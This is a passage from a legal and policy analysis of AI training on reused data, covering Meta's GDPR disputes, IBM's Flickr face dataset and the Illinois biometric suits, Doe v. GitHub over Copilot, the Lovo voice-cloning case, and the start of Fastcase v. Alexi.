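A Dutch foundation, SOMI, brought the next emergency application in June 2025, after training had begun. The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed it on 12 August because the matter was not urgent enough. MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* reports SOMI's claim that a German ruling refusing to stop Meta nevertheless showed a breach of the GDPR. But a court that dismisses an application for lack of urgency does not normally need to decide whether the defendant broke the law.

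In February 2026 SOMI filed a collective action in Germany, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026). SOMI is seeking damages for users and better protection for adults and minors whose data Meta used. A collective action is better suited to the compatibility question than an emergency application, because the court will have time to hear technical evidence and can refer questions to the Court of Justice. The DPC had asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working.

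Pesch also found that an objection covers less than a user might expect. Meta states in its form that it does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so a friend can add a private message to the training data without the sender knowing. Pesch still credits Meta with giving users more control than its rivals did, since many X users learned from a viral post that X was training on their posts by default.

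In October 2026 Meta extended its claims from people's posts to businesses' websites. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports that new terms for business accounts would have let Meta use "any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" to develop, improve and train its products, including sites merely connected to a Meta account. After protests from artists and small firms, Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. Removing "train" restricted Meta less than it seemed to, because a company can describe training as developing a product.

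Meta paused the terms altogether on 5 November (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*). Even during the pause, the advertising terms already in force let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*), which many advertisers had not realised.

Britain's competition regulator has opened a separate investigation into Meta's AI terms for publishers' content (Stanciuc (2026), in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*). Publishers may accept terms they dislike because they depend too heavily on Facebook to leave. Competition law can address this problem, which consent handles badly.

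### Developing and deploying a model in the UK

In September 2024 Meta announced that it was resuming its paused plan to train AI on British users' posts, with training to begin in the coming months. The ICO did not formally approve the plan and said Meta was responsible for showing that it was complying with the law.

In its consultation on generative AI that year, the ICO treated collecting data, developing a model and building an application on the model as stages with separate purposes. It kept this position after 192 organisations and 22 members of the public responded. Each stage needs its own legal basis, and a developer that reuses data from an earlier stage has to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

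Meta therefore could not justify training on the woman's post by pointing to an assistant it might later build. It would have to explain why developing Llama is compatible with showing her photograph. If another company then adapted Llama to screen job applicants, that company would need to define its own purpose and be responsible for any personal data it used. Treating development and later uses separately stops a developer from justifying all of them by describing only the most harmless one.

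The industry paper *GDPR & AI* argues that the law should accept "developing and building a general purpose AI model" as a legitimate purpose in itself, because nobody can foresee every use at the time of training. The ICO expects developers to be more specific by considering what kinds of application a model could lead to and what it will be able to do. It warned that very broad purposes make it hard to explain what the processing covers. The industry is right that a developer cannot list uses its customers have not yet invented, but the developer can say whether it will release the model for download, whether the model will generate images of people, and which uses its licence forbids. Those details would help the woman decide whether to object. Even if building a general-purpose model were a specific enough purpose, it would still have to be compatible with the original one.

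### Article 88c and the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus would write Meta's legal basis into the GDPR. Under the proposed Article 88c, a company could, "where appropriate", rely on legitimate interests for processing that is necessary to develop or operate an AI system or model, unless another EU or national law requires consent or people's interests override the company's, especially if those people are children. The company would have to minimise the data, guard against leaks of data that the model retains, and tell people more about the training.

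The company would also have to give people an unconditional right to object, whereas Article 21 lets it refuse an objection by citing compelling grounds. Meta already offers its users an objection form, and they would then be able to insist on one.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, assessed the package in June 2026. Its report welcomed the package overall, but its criticisms were more specific than its praise. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were among the members that supported the project, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its content.

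- The words "where appropriate" might add a fourth condition to the three-step test, and nobody knows what it would require. The Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor made the same complaint in February, and considered the article essentially unnecessary.
- National parliaments could bring back a consent requirement, so Meta might be able to train on posts from one country but not on those from its neighbour.
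- The article mentions only the interests of the company itself, whereas the ordinary rule also counts those of third parties.

CERRE argues that unclear wording hurts small developers most, because large companies can spread the legal costs. This is true, but clear wording would also help Meta more than most developers. Meta already holds about twenty years of posts, and its terms forbid others to scrape them, so a small rival with the same legal basis would have far less to train on.

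CERRE also suggests that people may now reasonably expect whatever the AI Act permits, so compliance with that law should count in a developer's favour. This could work for a post written today, but the woman who posted in 2012 could not have known about a law that the EU passed twelve years later. CERRE itself quotes the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that people's expectations will often not favour training.

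The package is not yet law, and the European Parliament has yet to adopt its position. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May on the separate part that amends the AI Act. Even if Article 88c survives the negotiations, it will mainly confirm what the Board and the Cologne court have already accepted. Unless legislators address the question, it would remain doubtful whether training on the 2012 post is compatible with its original purpose.

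### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain changed purpose limitation more directly with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which introduced the UK's version of the compatibility test and listed purposes that are always compatible, such as responding to emergencies, detecting crime, protecting vulnerable people and collecting tax. The Act also created "recognised" legitimate interests, for which a company does not have to do the balancing test. AI training is on neither list, so Meta must still weigh the compatibility factors and pass all three steps of the legitimate interests test to train on British posts.

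The Act's definition of scientific research may matter more, because research is exempt from the compatibility test. The definition covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. A company that publishes its methods could plausibly argue that developing a new kind of model is research, and that claim would be harder to reject in Britain than under the EU Board's six draft indicators. Rolling out an assistant to Facebook users would be much harder to describe as research, which is another reason to treat development and deployment separately.

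The Act is stricter about data collected with consent. A company generally has to ask people again before using their data for a new purpose, with exceptions for some public purposes. This gives companies a reason to avoid relying on consent, since data collected on another basis is easier to reuse.

### India has no legitimate-interests ground

Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, a company needs one of two grounds to process personal data: consent for a purpose it has specified, or one of a short list of "legitimate uses", which include medical emergencies, certain state services and some employment purposes. The Act has no general ground that lets a company weigh its own interests against other people's rights. The government's rules of November 2025 gave companies 18 months before the main duties apply.

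For private data, Indian law is far stricter than European law. To train on an Indian user's private messages, Meta would have to ask for her consent, and could not rely on a balancing test and a form for objections.

However, the Act does not apply to personal data that a person has made public herself, such as details she shares on social media while blogging. If the woman with the knee operation had lived in Mumbai, the Act would not protect her caption about herself, and Meta would need neither consent nor a compatible purpose. Her brother would be better protected than he is in Germany. He did not publish the photograph, so the exclusion would not cover his data, and Meta would need his consent or one of the listed uses. Since Meta could hardly obtain consent from everyone who appears in other people's pictures, a strict reading would rule out training on many public photographs.

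## Openly licensed photos and code used for training: Flickr and GitHub

Many photographers and programmers license their work to everyone. A Creative Commons licence on a photo, or an open-source licence on a program, lets strangers copy it without asking. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a collection of about 100 million photos that Flickr users had shared under Creative Commons licences. In January 2019 IBM used this collection to publish Diversity in Faces, a set of measurements of about a million people's faces.

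### How IBM measured a million faces

IBM's stated aim was fairness. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) points out that earlier face datasets were unbalanced. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, 77% of the faces were male and 81% had lighter skin. A system trained on such pictures tends to make more mistakes with underrepresented groups, so IBM wanted to give researchers a way to measure how varied a dataset is.

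Yahoo's collection listed web addresses, and IBM's software had to fetch the photos.

1. The software checked that the address still worked and that the photo had a Creative Commons licence. If not, it moved on.
2. A neural network looked for faces in the photo.
3. A second program marked 68 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes. The software discarded faces that were too small or turned away from the camera.
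4. It then calculated ten sets of measurements for each remaining face, including the distances between features, symmetry, skin colour, and estimated age and gender.

Skin colour, for instance, was expressed as an angle in degrees, arctan((L − 50) / b), where L is the skin's lightness from 0 to 100 and b is its yellowness. When b = 15, the angle is about 53 degrees for skin with L = 70 and about −34 degrees for skin with L = 40.

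Merler and colleagues acknowledge that the photos reflect the people who happen to use Flickr, so the collection, a tool for studying diversity, was not balanced either. This weakens the argument that fairness required these photos, because a smaller group of paid volunteers, chosen for variety, might have served the same study.

### The licence comes from the photographer

A Creative Commons licence is a standard permission, written by the non-profit Creative Commons, that a copyright owner can attach to a work. It lets anyone copy and share the work for free if they follow the licence's conditions. Every version requires credit to the author. Some also forbid commercial use or changes to the work, or require people who adapt the work to share the result under the same licence. The owner cannot withdraw the permission from someone already using the work under it.

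The current version of the licences expressly excludes the privacy rights of the people pictured, which the photographer could not license anyway. Suppose a friend photographs a guest at a wedding in Chicago and puts the photo on Flickr under a Creative Commons licence. IBM can then download the photo with valid copyright permission and measure the guest's face, although she has agreed to nothing and may not know the photo is online. The example is typical, since Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found that "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in a sample of the photos.

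IBM's defenders focused on the photographers. In *IBM's Facial Recognition Database*, a post on a health law blog, Harlow (2019) objected to news reports that IBM had "scraped" the pictures, because IBM had used licensed ones. That correction is fair on copyright, but it doesn't address the concerns of the people in the pictures. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) also distinguished licensed from scraped pictures, and reported that many of the photographers had not imagined this use either. One photographer told NBC News, which broke the story, that none of the people in his pictures had any idea their images were being used this way.

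Removing photos from the data set was also hard. IBM sent it only to academic and corporate research teams, so people could not look themselves up until NBC built a search tool. According to CBS News, a photographer who found her pictures of a school friend's family in the data set had to email IBM to ask for their removal. Robitzki's *Finders Keepers* cites NBC's finding that IBM deleted only four of another photographer's more than 1,000 photos.

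Harvey argues that IBM broke the licences too, since many of the photos required credit and IBM gave none. IBM had a possible defence, because *Use and Fair Use*, a March 2019 statement by Creative Commons, describes the data set as containing links to the photos, and Creative Commons accepts a link as credit in some circumstances. A link to the photo's Flickr page would probably count as credit, because the page names the photographer, but a link to the image file alone would not. No photographer seems to have tested this defence in court.

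### The Illinois lawsuits

The wedding guest's best legal option was the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, the consent law behind one of the suits against Clarifai. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional one. In 2020, Illinois residents whose photos were in the data set sued IBM and four companies that they said had used the data.

IBM argued that the Act excludes photographs. The judge rejected this argument and let five claims under the Act go forward, along with one for unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at the plaintiffs' expense), according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. This was the plaintiffs' most useful ruling, because it held that the Act can cover measurements taken from a photograph even though it does not cover the photograph itself.

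| Defendant | How the case ended | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | The plaintiffs agreed to drop their claims | An agreement; no final ruling |
| FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to end the case | An agreement; no final ruling |
| Microsoft | The judge ruled for the company in October 2022, before trial | Too little of its conduct took place in Illinois, and it had not used the data to improve its products |
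| Amazon | The judge ruled for the company on the same day | The same two reasons |
| Google | A judge dismissed the claims in March 2024; the plaintiffs amended their suit and the parties settled in October 2025 | An undisclosed settlement |

The claims failed mainly because of where the events took place. Illinois's Act does not apply to conduct outside the state, and Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces litigation means for biometric technologies* reports that every court to decide the question found that the events had not happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The judge in the Microsoft case added that even storing the data on an Illinois server would not have been a strong enough connection. The wedding guest would lose for the same reason. She lives in Chicago and the wedding took place there, but the Act's reach depends on where the company handled the data,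 and other people had scanned her face before Microsoft or Amazon obtained the data.

In Inside Privacy's account, the photographers' licences played no part in these outcomes. No court has therefore decided whether IBM needed the consent of the people in the photos. Google's settlement does not resolve that question either, and MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) does not report its terms.

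### From a research data set to a product

IBM said it had made the data set for research, not for commercial purposes. This matters because the filter that Merler and colleagues describe accepted photos under any Creative Commons licence, including those that forbid commercial use. Whether a use is commercial under those licences depends on its main purpose, so a company can do non-commercial research, and giving researchers free measurements may well qualify.

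Each company that downloads the data has to apply the test again, so Microsoft and Amazon could not have relied on IBM's purpose to justify their own. They wanted to know whether the data would make their face recognition products work better for more people. Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022) notes that neither company went on to use the data. An evaluation of this kind is much closer to commerce than IBM's research, and training a product on the photos would have been commercial on any ordinary reading.

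*Public Access, Private Faces* describes MegaFace, another Flickr collection, which contains nearly four million photos of 672,000 people and became one of the largest open data sets for training face recognition. Merler and colleagues report that accuracy on its test rose from 50–60% to 99.9%. The photographers had chosen licences that allow commercial use, so a company would not breach them merely by training a commercial product on MegaFace. It could still be liable under the Illinois Act for using people's faces, at least if it did the work in Illinois.

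Harvey concludes from the history of these collections that choosing a Creative Commons licence made a photo more likely to end up in a face recognition data set. IBM skipped photos whose owners had reserved all their rights. Photographers who generously shared their work therefore exposed the people in their pictures to a greater risk of being included.

Stricter licence conditions may not help a photographer much, because they matter only where the user needs the owner's permission. Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* says that copyright law often permits training, so the conditions have "limited application". Where an exception such as fair use covers the copying, a company may train a commercial model on photos marked non-commercial. But Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* stresses that the law varies by country and that the conditions sometimes do apply.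 Where they do, the organisation expects developers to credit their sources, for example by linking to the data set. If developers publicly share a model that builds on share-alike material, it expects them to release the model under the same licence.

### How licence terms get lost

Developers who want to follow a licence's conditions need to know what they are, and missing or wrong licence information was a problem before the current generation of models. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text data sets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

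Developers share data sets and models on the website Hugging Face, and programmers build many of these models into applications whose code they publish on GitHub. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 364,000 data sets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. When programmers built a model into an application, they removed restrictive terms in 35.5% of cases by releasing the application under a permissive licence, meaning one with few conditions.

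A licence condition can be lost without anyone being dishonest. Say a university publishes a collection of medical questions for non-commercial use only. A hobbyist trains a model on it and uploads the model under a permissive licence, perhaps without thinking about the data. A start-up finds the model, sees that its licence allows commercial use, and builds a paid app. The start-up checked the model's licence but not the dataset's, so it missed the university's condition.

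The 35.5% figure measures mismatched licences, and some of those mismatches will be lawful. Many licence conditions apply only when someone distributes a work, so an app that only uses a model may not breach them. Whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data is also unsettled. Even so, a rate that high means an application's own licence is poor evidence of what the people who supplied the data agreed to.

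Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that checks almost 200 licence clauses against one another and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, but it cannot check a data set that nobody has declared. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) maps a similar chain of 12,180 GitHub projects, 3,988 language models and 708 data sets. It relies on what developers enter on each model's page, so it cannot link a model to its training data if the developer left that information blank.

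### Doe v. GitHub

Programmers who wrote open-source code have gone to court themselves. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the world's largest host of open-source code. Most of the licences there let others use and change the code but require them to keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text with any copy. GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot, a paid assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. According to the programmers' complaint, the companies trained it on billions of lines of public code, including all available public repositories on GitHub.

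Suppose a programmer publishes a function for sorting dates, with her name and the licence at the top of the file. Someone else later asks Copilot for such a function and gets one nearly identical to hers, without the name or the licence. He cannot credit her because he doesn't know she wrote the original.

A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word. Their claims included fraud, unjust enrichment, negligence and unfair competition. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in two rounds, leaving three. One was under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering copyright information such as an author's name. The other two were for breach of contract, one over the open-source licences and the other over the sale of the licensed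 code.

Judge Tigar then dismissed the DMCA claim as well, and the programmers appealed, arguing in *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* that the section does not require an identical copy. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The judges accepted that the programmers had the right to sue because they faced a substantial risk of harm, but held that Copilot writes new code that never contained the copyright information, and that someone who leaves it out of a new work "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything".

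On this reasoning, a program that copies the date function's file and deletes the first three lines breaks the law, while a model that writes out the same function from what it learned in training does not. The result is the same for the woman who wrote the function. But the distinction follows the wording of the statute, which forbids removing the information and creates no general duty to give credit. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an industry group's commentary, acknowledges that a close match can still be evidence that somebody removed the information.

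The programmers also argued that the companies stripped the copyright information from the code before training. This argument fits the statute better because it involves deleting something from an existing copy. The court refused to consider it because the programmers had not properly raised it. The judges wrote that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." CCIA's headline, which credits the ruling with saving AI training, is therefore hard to reconcile with the opinion. Another group of programmers could make the argument about stripped copyright information with evidence of how a company prepared its data.

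The digital rights group EFF, which often opposes large technology companies, also welcomed the ruling. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) calls the claim an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. In an interview for *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, warned that it is "very easy to overread this decision". She noted that the court left open whether the generated code infringes copyright. The two contract claims are still before the district court.

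### Does an open licence permit every use?

The companies' best argument is that open-source licences are meant to allow uses the author did not foresee. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source, will not approve a licence that restricts the fields in which people may use the software. A programmer cannot, for example, forbid its use in weapons research and still call the code open source. Skadden's *Ruling on motion to dismiss sheds light* (2023) concludes that the programmers could not claim that training itself was an infringing use, because the licences generally do not restrict use. Owners of proprietary code might be able to make that claim.

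This is largely right about purpose. The woman in Cologne who thanked her brother on Facebook in 2012 had reason to expect that Meta would only show her post to people. The programmer gave up that kind of expectation when she chose her licence, so her complaint that nobody had heard of Copilot when she published her code is weak.

The reply is that her permission had a condition, which applies to every purpose, whether or not she foresaw it. Duane O'Brien, the Open Source Initiative's executive director, told Vaughan-Nichols that nearly every open-source licence is "unambiguous about the obligation to keep the copyright notice and attribution intact". The condition is modest, since someone who meets it may sell the code or, under many licences, build a closed product on it.

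It is hard to decide when the condition applies. Companies can easily keep the notices in the files they train on. Most of what Copilot then writes is not close enough to any one person's code to count as a copy, and a company could not reasonably credit every author whose work affected the model's parameters. For the near-verbatim passages in the complaint, a company could search the output for long matches with public code and show the user the licence. The contract claim is much stronger for those passages than for training as a whole.

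If the programmers win their contract claim, they may not recover much money. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a financial loss, and it is hard to show one over code its author gave away. The DMCA claim would have carried damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, without proof of loss. Without that claim, the companies have less reason to settle, and the programmers would probably do better to ask the court to order Copilot's owners to supply the missing credits.

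## Voice recordings made for research and sold as synthetic voices: Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sold recordings to a single buyer, whereas the programmers who sued GitHub had offered everyone the same licence. Before handing over the recordings, the actors asked what they were for. They say the buyer was Lovo, a start-up that sells synthetic voices, and that it later used the recordings for a different purpose.

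### What Lovo told the actors

Lovo asked the federal court in New York to dismiss the case before either side had proved anything, so Judge Oetken (2025) had to assume in *Opinion and Order* that the actors' account was true. Both deals were made on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace.

In May 2020 a user called User25199087, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only", with the research to be internal and academic. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the buyer would use the scripts only for that project, and the buyer replied, "The scripts will not be used for anything else". He also got the buyer to confirm that nobody would rearrange them. He then delivered the recordings for $1,200.

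In October 2019, Sage sold recordings to a buyer called "tomlsg", whom the actors identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee. He told her that she would be reading "test scripts for radio ads" that would "only be consumed internally" and so would "not require rights of any sort". When she asked whether anyone would broadcast them, he gave the same answer. Lovo paid her $400.

In July 2023 the actors listened to a podcast whose synthetic narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling that voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", and the actors soon found Sage's voice on sale as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers objected, Lovo acknowledged making both characters from the Fiverr recordings but called this "fully permissioned". It said sales were negligible and it had removed the voices. The actors say both voices stayed available.

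Text-to-speech models generally learn from recordings matched with the words spoken, so recordings of an actor reading a known script are well suited to training them. Once a model has learned a speaker's pitch, timbre and rhythm, a customer can type any sentence and hear it in that voice. Lehrman had worried that someone might splice his words into new sentences, but a voice clone can produce new sentences without splicing.

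### The July 2025 ruling

Lovo wanted every claim dismissed. Oetken kept four and let the actors rewrite a fifth.

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The messages recorded the sale, the price and the limits on use |
| New York publicity law | Survived | Lovo sold recognisable copies of the voices without written consent |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo told subscribers they were getting full commercial rights |
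| Copyright: playing Sage's recording in promotions | Survived | Lovo's licence did not cover promotion |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, with permission to rewrite | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed | Imitating a recording is not copying it |
| Copyright: clips made by subscribers | Dismissed | The actors did not show that any subscriber had copied an original recording |
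| Trademark: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who made it |
| Federal false advertising | Dismissed | A false claim to hold rights does not misdescribe the product's nature or quality |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim, and the actors had not alleged the right kind of loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | New York's publicity statute displaces such claims |

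The contract claim nearly failed because New York law requires a written agreement for a contract that the parties cannot complete within a year, and Lovo's promise had no end date. Oetken held that online messages could count as writing and a screen name as a signature. If Lovo's employee had made the same promise by telephone, a court probably would not have enforced it. In the Havasupai case, the explanation that most favoured the donors was only spoken.

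Copyright in a sound recording covers only the sounds actually recorded. US law expressly lets others make a new recording that imitates them, however closely, and the same rule applies to a voice clone that speaks new sentences. Lovo may therefore have infringed Sage's copyright by playing a few seconds of her recording to investors in 2020, but not by selling unlimited new speech in her voice. Oetken declined to extend copyright to the voice itself.

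Training is harder to classify, because a company normally copies recordings to train on them, whatever the model later produces. The actors had said only that Lovo used their voices to train its software, Genny, so the judge could not tell which of their rights it had infringed. He thought they might easily be able to add the missing detail. Lovo also raised fair use, in a single sentence, and he did not decide whether that defence applied.

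New York's publicity law fits cloning much better. It forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law did not cover digital replicas of living people, because legislators had added a section on replicas of the dead in 2021. But New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a living person's portrait, so legislators had no need to add a similar section for the living. Giving the voices invented names did not help Lovo either. The one-year time limit was a more serious obstacle to the claim, because Lovo had published the voices well over a year before the lawsuit. Oetken thought the claim might still be in time because Genny keeps producing new clips.

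The actors could not base a consumer protection claim on what Lovo had told them, because they were sellers in those deals, not consumers. They could sue as competitors who had lost business because Lovo misled its subscribers. Those subscribers paid for full commercial rights but could be liable for using the voices.

The trademark claim failed because clients buy Lehrman's voice for its sound, not as a sign of a product's source. Oetken compared it to photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar, which an appeals court had treated as the calendar's contents and not as a mark of its publisher. He worried that allowing the claim would let an established actor sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar. That is a good reason for caution because trademark infringement does not require intent to imitate.

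### What a message adds to the standard terms

Suppose a third actor had sold Lovo the same kind of recording on Fiverr without asking what it was for. Fiverr's terms give the buyer of a voice-over basic rights to use it forever and "for any purpose except for commercials, radio, television and internet commercial spots". Promoting a product or broadcasting an advertisement costs extra, and Lovo concedes that it did not buy those packages. The third actor could therefore object if Lovo played her recording to promote itself, but her objection to training would be much weaker, because training is neither a commercial nor a broadcast.

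Lovo made this argument against Lehrman and Sage too. Oetken rejected it for the time being because their messages could plausibly have overridden Fiverr's standard terms, narrowing a licence for almost any purpose to a single purpose. Whether they did would depend on facts such as whether the parties had accepted the terms before or after the messages.

Publicity law would help the third actor only if people could recognise her. Lovo has advertised Genny as built from "1000s of voices". If Lovo had used her recording only to improve Genny's English in general, listeners would not hear her in the result, and New York's statute would not apply. Under the standard terms, she would then probably have no claim. Lehrman would still have a claim even if no one could hear him in the product, because Lovo promised to limit its use of his recordings.

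The exact wording matters because "research" alone might have covered a company's work on its own software. IBM, for example, described its collection of faces as research. "Academic" is narrower, and the actors allege that academic voice research is a distinct field that does not include building commercial models. Lovo could also have argued that a promise about "scripts" protected the text and not the voice. Oetken read the messages as limits on the recordings, which is more natural because Lehrman was selling his reading of the scripts.

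An actor can also prove a loss more easily than an open-source programmer can. Fiverr sells voice rights in tiers, so the permission Lovo did not buy has a market price. A fraud claim would have been a poor substitute for the contract claim, because New York limits fraud damages to the victim's out-of-pocket losses, and both actors had received their fees.

Someone who posts on Facebook cannot negotiate a promise with Meta first. Negotiated promises also differ from person to person, which complicates a class action. Lehrman and Sage proposed a class of everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission, but a court would have to read each actor's messages to decide who had a contract like theirs. Standard terms give users less protection, but everyone who accepted them can make the same argument.

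A promise also binds only the party that made it, so Clarifai owed nothing to OkCupid's users. The same weakness mattered to the actors when Lovo could no longer continue.

### Bankruptcy before a ruling on training

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a running list of filings on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo again moved to dismiss the training claim. The actors' brief, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc. Entry 55* (2025), describes Lovo's training process and its effect on the market for their recordings, which would matter to a fair use defence. In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo called the rewritten claim "conclusory, speculative, and factually unmoored from generally available information".

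Oetken had scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026. On 27 May, three weeks after the deadline for gathering evidence, Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and Oetken stayed the case the next day. No court has ruled on whether Lovo's training infringed copyright, and the contract claim has not reached trial.

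Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). A company with assets worth almost fourteen times its liabilities does not usually need to liquidate, so the liabilities estimate presumably leaves out most of what the actors might win. The Miami Herald reports that the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing.

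Lovo's software may still be sold. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy issues raised by generative AI ownership licensing and asset values* (2026) explains that bankruptcy law allows sales "free and clear" of existing claims if certain conditions are met. A buyer who had promised Lehrman nothing could argue that it was not bound by Lovo's promise. But if that buyer sold the Kyle Snow voice to customers in New York, it would itself be using Lehrman's voice in trade, and publicity law would apply to it directly. The statute may therefore protect the actors even if they can no longer enforce the contract. It would not help them if the buyer kept only the general model and dropped the two voices.

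### Other speakers' suits

Few of the people now suing over voice data have anything like Lehrman's messages. The nearest comparison is in music, where the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in New York in June 2026, alleging that the labels had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians (Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*). The union relies on a collective agreement that covers many performers, so its case does not depend on each performer's messages. But its complaint is about payment, so winning would not show that its members could have refused the licensing.

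Other speakers have agreed only to a platform's standard terms. In a proposed class action alleging that Meta secretly captures Facebook users' voiceprints (measurements that can identify a speaker), a federal judge in California said that Meta's own privacy and use terms would be "controlling" (Law360, *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*). In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Messenger user's claim that collecting his voiceprint broke an anti-hacking law (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026)). A judge had let an Illinois woman's case under her state's biometric privacy law continue in June, because it was still unclear whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her (Law360, *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). These three suits concern the collection of voiceprints, while litigation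 against Otter.ai alleges that the company trained its transcription tool on users' conversations (Ruehr, *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*). Other people on a recorded call may not have accepted the platform's terms at all.

The largest group of suits appears to involve no contract between speaker and developer. Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators, including the Chicago journalist Carol Marin, have brought nine cases in the city's federal court. The defendants are Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026). Google and Meta were asking for dismissal by 4 August (MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026)). The plaintiffs rely on privacy, publicity and consumer fraud laws, mainly the Illinois biometric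 statute, and make no copyright claim.

Illinois's biometric privacy law sets fixed damages, so speakers do not have to prove a financial loss. They do have to show that a company took a voiceprint, and a developer can reply that its model learned how people speak without identifying anyone. The companies may also argue that the work happened outside Illinois, an argument that defeated the claims against Microsoft and Amazon over IBM's face data. A right-of-publicity claim is more promising where a product sounds like one particular person. In October 2026 a California judge let the former NPR host David Greene proceed against Google over a voice in its NotebookLM tool (Coats 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

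Apple's more basic objection to the Chicago suits is that the plaintiffs allege only that their recordings are on the internet and offer no facts suggesting that Apple trained on them. Outsiders can rarely see a developer's training data, so this objection could defeat people whose voices a company did use. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, argues that the voiceprint suits show why companies should track where voice data came from and how they used it. A court could order a company to produce such records. Lehrman and Sage had less trouble with proof because they knew who had bought their recordings and Lovo had said in writing that it made the two voices from them.

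## Legal databases licensed for research and used to build AI: Fastcase and Westlaw

Lehrman and Sage had only chat messages as proof of Lovo's promises, whereas companies that license data to each other usually sign a formal agreement. The wording of such an agreement can be just as hard to apply to a product that came later. In 2021 Fastcase, an American company with a searchable database of court decisions, licensed its data to a Toronto start-up called Alexi for "internal research purposes". Alexi went on to sell lawyers an AI research service built with the data, and the two companies are now disputing in federal court in Washington, D.C., what that phrase allows.

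### What Alexi licensed and what it built

In 2021 Alexi sold memos that answered lawyers' legal questions and cited the relevant cases. According to Fastcase's complaint, as reported in LawSites' *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025), staff attorneys prepared each memo within 24 hours, using software that found useful passages in past decisions. Fastcase agreed to supply Alexi with US case law and add new decisions every day.

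Section 1.7 of the agreement defined the permitted purpose as internal research and ruled out using the data "for commercial purposes or for any purpose which is competitive with Fastcase". Section 2.2 barred Alexi from selling, publishing, copying or distributing any part of the data without consent.

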